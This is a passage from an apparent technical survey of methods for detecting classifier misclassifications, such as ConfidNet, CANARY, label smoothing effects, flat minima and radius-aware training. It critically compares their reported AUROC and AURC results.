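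| CamVid | 84.4% | 68.3% | 85.0% | 48.5% | 50.5% |

ConfidNet came first in all six tests, but its AUROC exceeded MSP's by at most 0.7 points. The larger gains in AUPR-Error came mostly on MNIST, and Jaeger and colleagues later found no consistent advantage for ConfidNet over MSP in a bigger benchmark.

Training the same second network on correctness labels gave an AUPR-Error of 48.0% on CIFAR-10. More than half of the gain over MSP therefore came from having a second network, and the rest came from its unusual target. Making the second network deeper didn't help, according to *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a longer account of ConfidNet.

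### Too few mistakes to learn from

Any network that learns to recognise mistakes needs examples of them, and an accurate classifier makes few, especially on its own training data. It makes mistakes at a higher rate on held-out data, but setting images aside for the second network leaves fewer for training the classifier.

Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the classifier's training set and, separately, on a held-out tenth of the data. Using the held-out data lowered AUPR-Error from 57.3% to 33.4% for the simple MNIST network and from 49.9% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 (73.7% against 73.9%).

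The number of errors in each set helps explain this. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its 45,000 training images and 66.0% of the 5,000 held-out ones, so it made about 2,000 errors on the first set and 1,700 on the second. The MNIST networks were over 97% accurate on both sets, so the much smaller held-out set contained far fewer errors.

When a classifier makes few errors, researchers can also create more for a second network to learn from. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, used an MNIST classifier that was 99.65% accurate, which means only 35 errors in 10,000 test images. They covered part of each image with a black square and kept the images that the classifier then got wrong. They trained a small second network on the classifier's logits for these images, for images altered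 by attackers, and for images from other datasets.

On the patched errors, this network had an AUROC of 87.8% for MNIST, compared with 86.3% for MSP and 86.5% for Trust Score. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 69.8%, 67.6% and 65.8%. Aigrain and Detyniecki described the three methods as fairly similar at this task. Their network was far better at detecting most of the attacks and unfamiliar images, but it had trained on the same kinds of attacks and images. Patched images also differ from the ordinary images that a classifier gets wrong, so a network trained on patched ones may learn to recognise patches.

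### A wider gap between right and wrong, tested on music

*TCPα* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addressed both the overlapping targets and the shortage of errors. Its main task was to identify ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, from 30-second concert excerpts. The classifier chose among 12 ragas and made about one mistake for every eight correct answers.

Corbière and colleagues had already tried dividing the true-class probability by MSP. This gives every correct answer a target of exactly 1, but a narrow mistake can come very close. If the classifier gives the wrong raga 0.50 and the right one 0.49, the target is 0.98. Singh and colleagues enlarged the denominator for wrong answers only:

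target for a wrong answer = true-class probability / (MSP + true-class probability + α)

Correct answers keep a target of 1. With α = 1/12, the value they chose, the narrow mistake now gets a target of 0.49 / (0.50 + 0.49 + 0.083), or about 0.46. For any number of classes, the target for a wrong answer is below 1 / (2(1 + α)), so the gap between the targets for right and wrong answers is at least 1/2 even when α is 0, and it grows with α.

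This guarantee applies to the targets, not to what the second network learns to predict from them. Ordinary correctness labels separate correct and incorrect predictions even more widely, since they are 0 and 1, but a network trained on them in the same study had an AUROC of 76.8%, compared with 91.3% for one trained on the new target. The new target also distinguishes among the errors, as ConfidNet's does.

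Because mistakes were scarce, Singh and colleagues balanced the second network's training. They included 20 mistakes in each batch of 64 excerpts, reusing them as often as necessary, and gave extra weight to excerpts from ragas with few mistakes. The table gives the AUROC for each target with and without this balancing. MSP had an AUROC of 83.6%.

| Target | Ordinary training | Balanced training |
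|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | 85.1% | 97.4% |
| True-class probability divided by MSP | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| Margin-controlled target | 91.3% | 99.5% |

Balanced training helped every target. It raised the AUROC of ConfidNet's original target by 12 points, and switching to the new target then added only two more. Simply duplicating the mistakes lowered the new target's AUROC from 91.3% to 81.7%. Singh and colleagues suggest that duplication led to overfitting, although balanced training also reuses mistakes. In these experiments, they used correctness labels only as an alternative to balanced training, so we can't tell how well the two would work together.

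The evidence for using a positive α is weak. Singh and colleagues state that every positive value they tried beat α = 0, but in their results four of the six gave a lower AUROC than α = 0. The best value also has the same scores in the tuning experiments as in the main comparison, which suggests that they chose it using the test data.

The second network's AUROC of 99.5% is unusually high for detecting errors on familiar inputs, but it fell to 62.6% on a new collection of recordings of the same kind of music, well below MSP's 80.6%. Further training on 5% of the new collection's labelled examples raised the network's AUROC to 98.2%.

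One possible explanation is that the second network learned to recognise particular concerts. Excerpts from one concert share performers and recording conditions, so if they appeared in both the training and test data, the network could have flagged excerpts from concerts that the classifier tends to get wrong. Whatever the cause, the second network needs labelled examples from the place where it will be used.

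Singh and colleagues also tested the method on recognising vocal ornaments, using the settings they had chosen for ragas. AUROC was 77.1% for MSP, 92.3% for the true-class probability (ConfidNet's target), 92.9% for correctness labels and 95.8% for the new target. As with ragas, learning from mistakes gave most of the improvement.

### MetaErr: predicting mistakes from the image

A second network can predict the classifier's errors without using its features. In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on held-out images labelled by whether the classifier had got them right. The ResNet-50 can then predict whether the classifier will fail on an image before the classifier runs, which could save computation if the classifier takes a lot of compute.

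One study used a deliberately inaccurate classifier to get enough errors for its tests. The classifier was only 64% accurate on CIFAR-10, 23% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on SVHN, so the results are weak evidence of how the scores perform in the usual case, where mistakes are rare.

The reported results have a more serious problem. Some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies are above the limit that applies even to a perfect confidence score, which is the classifier's overall accuracy divided by the coverage:

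| Coverage | Highest possible accuracy | MSP | MetaErr | MetaErr and MSP averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 70.2% | 71.2% | 72.2% |

Averaging the figures over three runs can't explain the excess, because the limit applies to each run. Some of the competing methods also exceed the limit on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, so the evaluation is probably at fault.

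MetaErr's own figures on CIFAR-10 almost exactly match the limit without exceeding it. To achieve them, MetaErr would have to rank nearly every mistake below nearly every correct answer, even for ambiguous photographs. Totakura and Chakraborty conclude that MetaErr and MSP contain complementary information, which may be true, but impossible accuracies can't establish it.

### Spectral analysis of the hidden layers

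Most of these methods use features from near the end of the network. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) instead uses features from five points throughout a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The method is based on the idea that the features of misclassified images change more abruptly from one layer to the next. It treats the features at each point as a signal, like a sound recording, and measures the signal's frequencies, its patterns at different scales and simple statistics such as its average and spread. A second network then predicts from these measurements whether the ResNet-50 misclassified the image.

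The method's average AUROC was 79.0%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points over three training runs. The runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one was no better than chance. Arunan J acknowledges this instability but still presents the method as a large improvement over existing scores, which had AUROCs of 50% to 56%, except for one at 33%.

Those baselines are not credible. MSP scored 50.5%, no better than guessing, on a classifier with 94% accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 93% for MSP on CIFAR-10, and Corbière and colleagues reported 91.5%. Results vary between networks, but a fall to chance for MSP and several related scores at once suggests a fault in the test. The run that scored 90.9% would be unremarkable compared with the usual figures for MSP.

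The evidence for the underlying idea is also weak. The average change in frequencies between layers was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each group. This difference is statistically significant because the test used 10,000 images, but by itself it would give an AUROC of only about 54%. Removing the frequency measurements from the full method raised its AUROC from 90.9% to 95.8%. The mistakes used to train and test the second network both came from the validation set, so its better runs may partly reflect memorised images.

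*SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (2025) compares a new input's activations in any chosen layer with those from past correct and incorrect predictions for the same class. The method performed about as well as two leading methods. In the networks and datasets tested, the output layer was the most informative, and adding earlier layers didn't necessarily help.

### CANARY, step by step

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, returns to distances between features, but uses them to supplement MSP instead of replacing it. It requires no retraining. It starts by storing the features of the training images that the classifier gets right, and then scores a new image in four steps:

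1. Remove the main feature directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the stored features vary most. CANARY subtracts the part of the new image's features that lies along the top 512. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a remainder, or residual, with 256 dimensions.
2. Measure how unusual the residual is for the predicted class. If the classifier answers "cat", CANARY finds the distance to the 100th-nearest residual among correctly classified cats.
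3. Convert the distance and MSP to percentiles. A distance percentile of 0.05 means that only 5% of correctly classified validation images were further from their predicted class. An MSP percentile of 0.40 means that 40% of them had a lower MSP.
4. Combine the two percentiles:

combined score = w × ln(MSP percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(distance percentile)

The weight w comes from ordinary validation images. It was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, and the difference can change which answer the user trusts more:

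| Answer | MSP percentile | Distance percentile | Score at w = 0.95 | Score at w = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.40 | 0.05 | −1.02 | −1.54 |
| "dog" | 0.30 | 0.60 | −1.17 | −1.00 |

"Cat" ranks first at the higher weight because its MSP is higher, but "dog" overtakes it at the lower weight because the dog image looks much more typical of its predicted class.

### Which parts of CANARY matter

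Shin and Kim arrived at this design by varying three choices separately: how to remove the main directions, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with its predicted class or with all the training images. On ViT-B/16, comparing with the predicted class mattered most, changing the distance score's AUROC by 5.6 points. The method for removing directions changed it by 2.1 points, and the distance measure by 1.5.

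When they combined the distance with MSP, the 5.6-point advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, and it was similarly small on the other networks. Their explanation is that MSP already reflects how clearly an image belongs to its predicted class, so a distance that measures the same thing adds little. This would also explain why feature-based scores can look promising alone but add little to MSP. Comparing with the predicted class still helped on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. There, comparing with all the training images made the combined score worse than MSP on ViT-B/16.

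Measuring the distance to neighbours was safer than fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each class. ViT-B/16 had residuals that were close to bell-shaped, but ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B4 and two other networks had many more extreme values. The neighbour distance performed best on those four networks and nearly best on ViT-B/16.

Removing the main directions seems much less important than Shin and Kim suggest when they argue that only the residual can add to MSP. They varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, and the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.21 points. On a network called Swin-B, where CANARY gained 0.79 points over MSP, it changed by less than 0.1 points. Most of that gain was therefore available without removing any directions. The clearest benefit of removing them is that there are fewer numbers to store and compare.

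### Results under distribution shift

The main tests used five networks and 77 altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, giving 385 conditions. Seventy-five of the versions add noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion at different strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the latter containing drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY did at least as well as MSP on E-AURC in 382 conditions and on AUROC in 379. Where its AUROC was worse than MSP's, the difference was at most 0.02 points.

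The table multiplies E-AURC by 1,000 and averages it over the 77 versions. The AUROC columns are for ordinary ImageNet validation images.

| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, distance alone | Weight on MSP | E-AURC, MSP | E-AURC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 74.7% | 0.95 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 72.2% | 0.95 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 77.1% | 0.80 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
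| Swin-B | 86.1% | 76.0% | 0.80 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 75.8% | 0.70 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

The count of 382 makes CANARY look more powerful than it is, because tiny and large improvements count equally. E-AURC fell by less than 1% on ViT-B/16 and by 11% on EfficientNet-B4. On the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R, it fell from 140.4 to 108.9. The count does show that adding the distance was rarely harmful. SIRC, which also combines softmax with information from the features, tied with CANARY on ResNet-50 but sometimes did noticeably worse than MSP.

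CANARY generally helped most where MSP was weakest on ordinary images. Shin and Kim checked this with a second version of ViT-B/16 that had the same design but different final training. On ordinary images, MSP had an AUROC of 86.5% for this version and 87.8% for the first. Under distribution shift, CANARY raised AUROC by an average of 0.42 points for the second version and 0.08 for the first.

A weak MSP may have a simpler fix, however. Cattelan and Silva greatly improved the ranking for a different EfficientNet by normalising its logits or tuning its temperature. Shin and Kim's 19 baselines include neither correction, so part of CANARY's gain may come from compensating for a problem that could be fixed using only the logits.

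The results also don't show how much CANARY helps with the basic problem of detecting errors on ordinary images. Shin and Kim report the AUROC of MSP and of the distance separately on these images, but not of the two combined. Because the weights were tuned to maximise AUROC on ordinary validation images, they suggest that the distance adds little for ViT-B/16 and more for EfficientNet-B4, but they don't show how large the gain is.

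CANARY can't detect an error that looks typical of the wrong class. If a dog's features resemble those of correctly classified cats in every respect, the answer "cat" has a high MSP and the features lie close to those of other cats. Trust Score would also fail because the nearest training examples would be cats. Shin and Kim suggest adding evidence from outside these features, such as a check on the original image.

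## Experiments that change how the network is trained

The methods in the previous section mostly leave the classifier unchanged and look for better evidence of whether its answers are right. Researchers have also changed how they train the classifier, hoping that its maximum softmax probability (MSP) will better separate right answers from wrong ones. Retraining changes which answers are wrong, so a fair test should report accuracy and AURC alongside AUROC to show whether a gain comes from better ranking, fewer errors or both.

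### Better calibration, worse ranking

Several training techniques improve calibration, and it would be natural to expect them to help with finding errors too. Zhu and colleagues tested this with three networks, ResNet110, WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network) and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each combination three times. Their tests included three popular techniques:

- Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog".
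- Label smoothing spreads a small share α of each label evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target for the true class falls from 1 to 0.91, and every other class gets 0.01.
- Focal loss multiplies the usual log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the true class. If γ is 2 and p is already 0.9, the loss shrinks to 1% of its usual size, so the network gains little by becoming even more confident.

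The table gives the results for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. AURC values here and below are multiplied by 1,000.

| Training | AUROC | AURC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.13% | 9.52 | 43.33% | 94.30% |
| Mixup | 86.21% | 16.27 | 40.71% | 94.69% |
| Label smoothing | 81.41% | 25.89 | 45.98% | 93.86% |
| Focal loss | 90.66% | 9.89 | 41.40% | 93.87% |

Mixup made the network slightly more accurate but raised AURC by 71%, so its confidence scores must have become worse at ranking correct answers above errors. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers, the mixup and label-smoothing networks accept about as many errors as the ordinary one (measured by FPR95). Their much lower AUROC must therefore come from stricter thresholds, where they have too many very confident errors.

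Mixup and label smoothing lowered AUROC for all six combinations of network and dataset, though by at most 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. A gain in accuracy can mask this drop. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, mixup raised accuracy by about two points and improved AURC from 89.1 to 87.4, even though AUROC and E-AURC got worse. Zhu and colleagues also found that popular calibration methods were harmful on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

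Focal loss had a smaller effect, lowering AUROC by 0.1 to 0.9 points in the other five combinations. Its small lead in the table doesn't appear in an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), where it scored 90.70% against 90.76% for ordinary training. But it improved calibration, cutting the expected calibration error of ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7%.

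Yan and Weng (2025) later tested mixup on CIFAR-10 in *RAT*. They report that it lowered AUROC from 92.4% to 89.9% for ResNet110 but raised it from 89.8% to 93.4% for WRN-28-10. Both networks were less accurate with mixup than without it, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found for these networks, so other differences in training may have affected the comparison.

### Why label smoothing disrupts the ranking

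Zhu and colleagues blame the fact that these techniques lower confidence on all examples, and they found that the average confidence of correct answers fell during training. But lowering every score doesn't necessarily change their order. A network that perfectly learned the smoothed labels would give less extreme probabilities but still rank the inputs correctly.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) looked for the missing step in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It*. Training moves each logit against the slope of the loss. For ordinary training, the expected slope for class k is p_k − π_k, where p_k is the softmax value and π_k is the true probability of the class. Label smoothing replaces π_k with (1 − α)π_k + α/K. For the predicted class, π_k is q(x), the true probability that the answer is right, so smoothing adds

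extra downward push on the top logit = α × (q(x) − 1/K).

Suppose a ten-class network gives two photographs an MSP of 0.9, but its answer has a 95% chance of being right for the first and only a 30% chance for the second. With α = 0.1, smoothing adds a downward push of 0.085 to the predicted class's logit for the first photograph and 0.02 for the second, so it pushes down the more reliable answer about four times as hard. If the second photograph probably shows some other class, smoothing also pushes down that class's logit, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

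This argument concerns the forces during training, and the network could behave differently on new images. Xia and colleagues therefore compared test predictions that had the same MSP. In a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, the wrong answers had higher top logits than the right ones, as the argument predicts. Without smoothing, right and wrong answers had about the same top logits.

They also trained ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and another network to label every pixel in street scenes, changing only α between runs. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy when the network answered everything, but as coverage fell, selective risk became higher than with ordinary training. Larger values of α made the increase bigger. To keep error on ImageNet at or below 1%, the smoothed networks had to decline almost every image.

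The effect was stronger on a mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and sketches, a kind of image the networks had not trained on. Of each network's 9,088 most confident answers (about 10% of the combined set), 168 were wrong with ordinary training, 470 with label smoothing at α = 0.1, and 905 with label smoothing at α = 0.3.

These findings may explain why some accurate ImageNet networks rank their answers poorly. Many of the networks that did badly in Cattelan and Silva's tests were trained with label smoothing, which developers often include by default because it improves accuracy. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, Cattelan and Silva's normalised logit, which needs no retraining, largely reversed the damage from label smoothing but made little difference to networks trained without it.

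Xia and colleagues' explanation of why normalisation works can't be complete. They argue that when two inputs have the same softmax values, normalisation gives a lower score to the one with the higher top logit. But their experiments first subtract the average logit, so two inputs with identical softmax values have identical logits and get the same score. Normalisation can then separate inputs with the same MSP only if they divide the remaining probability differently. The top logit is higher when that remainder is concentrated on a few other classes, and the normalised score is then usually lower.

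### The case for calibration

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, dispute the claim that calibration harms misclassification detection. They argue that many calibration methods treat every network as overconfident and leave some classes with too little confidence. Their alternative gives each class its own temperature:

T_k = T × (1 + γ × m_k)

where T is the ordinary temperature, m_k is positive for classes with too much confidence and negative for those with too little, and γ sets the size of the correction.

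Ao and colleagues' method reduced the calibration error of a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, from 3.8% to 1.1%. They then considered sending the least certain answers, as ranked by entropy, to experts. Only their method and ordinary temperature scaling beat the uncalibrated network on the remaining images. Their main evidence is plotted curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

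The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ao and colleagues adjusted the outputs of a trained network, whereas mixup, label smoothing and focal loss change what the network learns. Ao and colleagues also tested label smoothing, and their results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues. The network trained with label smoothing was the most accurate on the whole test set, but it was no longer the most accurate after only 5% of the images had gone to experts.

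### Ranking images by their training history

A more direct approach is to train the network to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Because a trained network makes so few errors on its training images, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, counted how often it had classified each image correctly throughout training. An image that it repeatedly misclassified is probably hard.

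Let c_i be the share of past attempts on image i that were correct, and s_i its current confidence score. For two images with c_i greater than c_j, the correctness ranking loss is

max(0, (c_i − c_j) − (s_i − s_j)).

Suppose the network has been right about one photograph 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and their MSPs are now 0.95 and 0.85. The accuracies differ by 0.3 but the MSPs differ by only 0.1, so the loss is 0.2. It falls to zero once the gap between the MSPs reaches 0.3. If the network has been right equally often about both photographs, the loss is zero whatever their MSPs. Moon and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary one and compare each image with only one other in its batch, so the extra computation is negligible.

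The ranking loss improved average AURC for all three networks tested on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with five training runs per combination. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AURC fell from 9.1 to 6.0 while accuracy slipped from 94.1% to 94.0%, so the gain came from better ranking of predictions by confidence. For DenseNet on CIFAR-100, AURC fell from 71.8 to 61.8 and accuracy rose by 1.4 points. About two fifths of that fall came from making fewer errors, as measured by the fall in the best AURC possible at the network's accuracy.

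Zhu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR tests with their own training settings. The ranking loss raised the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 93.6% but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose by only 0.6 points and AURC didn't improve. The method was also unreliable when some classes had very few training images. They suggest that the network learns such classes poorly, so its correct answers in them have low confidence, as errors do.

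### Self-adaptive training

Self-adaptive training, which appeared in Rabanser's comparison on CIFAR-100, also uses the network's past predictions, but to change the labels. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, designed it partly to cope with wrong labels in the training data. By default, the network learns from the original labels for the first 60 passes through the data. After that, each pass replaces an image's target with

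0.9 × old target + 0.1 × current softmax probabilities.

If the label is "cat" but the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 and "dog" 0.8, the target for "cat" falls from 1 to 0.92 after one pass. If the network's output stays the same, the target is about 0.48 after ten passes.

For selective classification, Huang and colleagues add an extra output for abstaining, an idea they share with Deep Gamblers. With t as the current target for the labelled class, the loss for one image is

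−t × log(probability of the labelled class) − (1 − t) × log(probability of abstaining).

The loss equals the ordinary log loss when t is 1. As t falls, training increasingly rewards the network for abstaining. The user then rejects the images with the highest abstention probabilities.

An extended account, *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), compares error rates on CIFAR-10 at different coverages. SelectiveNet, one of the methods compared, has a separate output for deciding whether to answer, according to *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026). It also has an auxiliary output that learns from every example, so that the network doesn't learn only from easy ones.

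| Coverage | MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
| 75% | 0.63% | 0.48% | 0.52% | 0.44% |

Self-adaptive training has the lowest error rate in every row, including the first, where the network can't reject any images. Most of its advantage over MSP at 90% coverage comes from this lower error rate before rejection. Out of every 100 images, rejecting ten removes 4.2 errors and leaves 2.6 with MSP, compared with 4.3 removed and 1.7 left with self-adaptive training.

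The ranking may still be better, since finding 4.3 of 6.05 errors is harder than finding 4.2 of 6.79. But a user could easily mistake the benefit of a more accurate classifier for that of a better way to abstain. Xia and colleagues note that a 2023 paper by Feng and others questioned how effective some of these specialised methods are.

### Flat minima

Training a network means searching for weights that make its loss small. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Zhu and colleagues proposed that flat minima should make errors easier to find. A change to the weights makes a right answer wrong only if another class then scores higher than the true one, so right answers that survive such changes probably have wide margins over the other classes.

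This gives a reason for right answers to be confident, but not for wrong answers to be less confident. To explain the lower confidence, Zhu and colleagues point to theoretical work linking flat minima to features that depend less on accidental patterns. With such features, an image would be less likely to strongly resemble the wrong class, so if the network misclassified it, the confidence would tend to be low.

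They also wanted to fix a problem they had seen late in training. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, accuracy kept rising while AUROC fell. Stopping early would have preserved the better ranking but left the classifier less accurate.

They used two existing methods for finding flat minima. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the network's weights from several points late in training. At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the slope at that point to update the original weights. Their own method, FMFP, combines the two. The results below are for ResNet110.

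| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AURC, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 9.5 | 94.3% | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correctness ranking loss | 93.6% | 6.6 | 93.6% | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| SWA | 93.8% | 5.8 | 94.1% | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| SAM | 94.2% | 4.9 | 94.8% | 86.1% | 75.2% |
| FMFP | 94.1% | 5.3 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 75.6% |

FMFP gives some of the clearest evidence of better ranking. On CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC by almost four points with almost no change in accuracy, and the whole improvement in AURC remains after subtracting the best AURC possible at each model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy also rose, fewer errors account for about 30% of the improvement in AURC. Flat-minimum training also prevented the fall in AUROC late in training, so early stopping was unnecessary.

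FMFP also outperformed the ranking loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, it raised ResNet110's average AUROC from 79.9% to 85.2%, while the ranking loss reached 82.6%. SWA and SAM, two different methods for finding flat minima, both help, which supports the idea that flatness is responsible. But the experiments don't establish this, because both methods change other aspects of training too.

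### OpenMix

OpenMix blends training images with outliers (images that belong to none of the known classes) and teaches the network to reject the blends, which serve as artificial examples of uncertain inputs. In experiments on CIFAR-10 by Zhu and colleagues, OpenMix improved both confidence ranking and accuracy. ResNet110's AUROC rose from 90.1% to 92.1% and its accuracy from 94.3% to 94.9%. WRN-28-10's AUROC rose from 93.1% to 94.8% and its accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2%. Training on outliers without blending them, a common method for OOD detection, didn't improve AUROC for either network.

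OpenMix's main drawback is that it needs extra data. For the CIFAR datasets, it used 300,000 outlier images, six times as many as the original training set. Yan and Weng developed radius-aware training (RAT) to avoid this requirement and retested OpenMix for comparison.

### Radius-aware training

RAT is based on the robust radius, which is the size of the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. The size of a change is the most it alters any single pixel value. Ideally, correct answers should have larger radii than wrong ones.

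Adversarial training, a standard defence against attacks, alters each training image slightly to *increase* its loss and trains on the result. In one of Yan and Weng's experiments, this roughly quadrupled the median radius of correct answers and tripled that of wrong ones. AUROC hardly changed, because both groups' radii had grown. Altering images to *reduce* their loss shrank the radii and again left AUROC about the same.

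RAT adds a loss on altered training images to the ordinary loss. If the network currently classifies an image correctly, RAT makes the image harder, which encourages a larger radius. If the network gets the image wrong, RAT makes it easier. The added loss can then be low even if the network still misclassifies the original image, provided the original is close to the boundary of the correct class.

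After training, the user can rank answers by MSP or by the estimated radius. A fast way to estimate the radius is to divide the logit gap between the predicted class and each other class by the rate at which the gap closes as the image changes, and take the smallest result. For example, if a gap of 1.0 closes by 0.2 for every change of 0.001 in the image, the estimated radius is 0.005. This method processed 825 images per second, compared with 952 for MSP and 60 for a more thorough search.

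The table gives AUROC, with accuracy in brackets. Its last column uses the more thorough search.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training, MSP | OpenMix | RAT, MSP | RAT, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 89.8% (97.6%) | 95.5% (97.1%) | 93.7% (97.6%) | 95.9% (97.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 92.4% (96.4%) | 92.1% (95.4%) | 94.1% (95.7%) | 94.8% (95.7%) |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 86.7% (82.4%) | 90.2% (83.3%) | 89.4% (82.1%) | 89.3% (82.1%) |
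| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.6% (76.8%) | 86.6% (75.3%) | 86.9% (76.4%) | 86.4% (76.4%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.4% (76.2%) | 86.7% (77.0%) | 86.8% (77.3%) | 84.7% (77.3%) |

OpenMix again improved AUROC in four of the five cases. The exception was ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, where Zhu and colleagues had found a two-point gain. The ordinary network in this retest was much more accurate than theirs and had a higher AUROC, which left less room for improvement.

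RAT with MSP raised AUROC in all five cases. On the CIFAR datasets, its accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training or slightly lower, so the improvement came from ranking correct predictions above errors more reliably. On ImageNet, AUROC rose by only 0.4 points, and about three fifths of the fall in AURC came from higher accuracy. The radius was a worse score than MSP on ImageNet, so its success on small images may not carry over to larger ones.

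The evidence for RAT's central idea, treating right and wrong answers differently, is weaker than the evidence for the method as a whole. Yan and Weng trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 in four ways, using the radius as the score each time. AUROC was 92.6% for standard training, 95.5% for ordinary adversarial training, 95.0% for the reversed version and 95.9% for RAT. RAT therefore improved on ordinary adversarial training by only 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs.

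### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the softmax probabilities of several separately trained networks and uses the largest average as its confidence score. If five networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, the confidence score is 0.58. The first network alone would have given a score of 0.95, but the ensemble's score is lower because the networks disagree. Averaging can also correct the answer when only a few of the networks are wrong.

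Moon and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles of five:

| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ResNet110) | AURC | E-AURC | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (DenseNet) | AURC | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary | 94.1% | 9.1 | 7.3 | 75.4% | 71.8 | 38.6 |
| One network, ranking loss | 94.0% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 76.8% | 61.8 | 32.6 |
| Five networks, ordinary | 95.4% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 80.3% | 47.4 | 26.7 |
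| Five networks, ranking loss | 95.6% | 3.7 | 2.7 | 80.9% | 45.6 | 26.0 |

The ordinary ensemble beat a single network with the ranking loss on every measure in the table. On CIFAR-10, most of its improvement in AURC also appears in E-AURC, which suggests better ranking. On CIFAR-100, about half of the AURC improvement came from a five-point rise in accuracy. Ensembles also did better in Rabanser's later comparison.

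An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. FMFP recovers part of the ensemble's benefit with one network. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, it reduced AURC from 89.1 to 67.1 for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100. Moon and colleagues used an ordinary ensemble with the same architecture and dataset, and reduced AURC from 87.2 to 54.9. The training settings differed, but the baselines were similar enough to suggest that the ensemble had a clear advantage.

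Zhu and colleagues also list an AUROC of 92.2% for an ensemble with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for FMFP. They took the ensemble's figure from another paper and give no accuracy or AURC for it, so the comparison doesn't establish that FMFP is the better choice.

Combining the ranking loss with ensembles can help, but less than their separate gains might suggest. At its usual weight, the ranking loss didn't improve the CIFAR-10 ensembles. Moon and colleagues suspect that it made the five networks disagree too little for averaging to help. They halved the weight for the results in the table, and even then the loss made the DenseNet ensemble on CIFAR-10 slightly worse, with an AURC of 3.2 instead of 3.0.

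## Comparisons across many datasets and architectures

Most of the results in the last three sections come from papers that introduce a method and test it on a handful of datasets. A benchmark compares many scores on the same tasks under the same rules, so a method can't look good merely because its inventors chose a favourable dataset. Several benchmarks have produced much the same result: no confidence score they tested beats MSP everywhere.

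### The FD-Shifts benchmark

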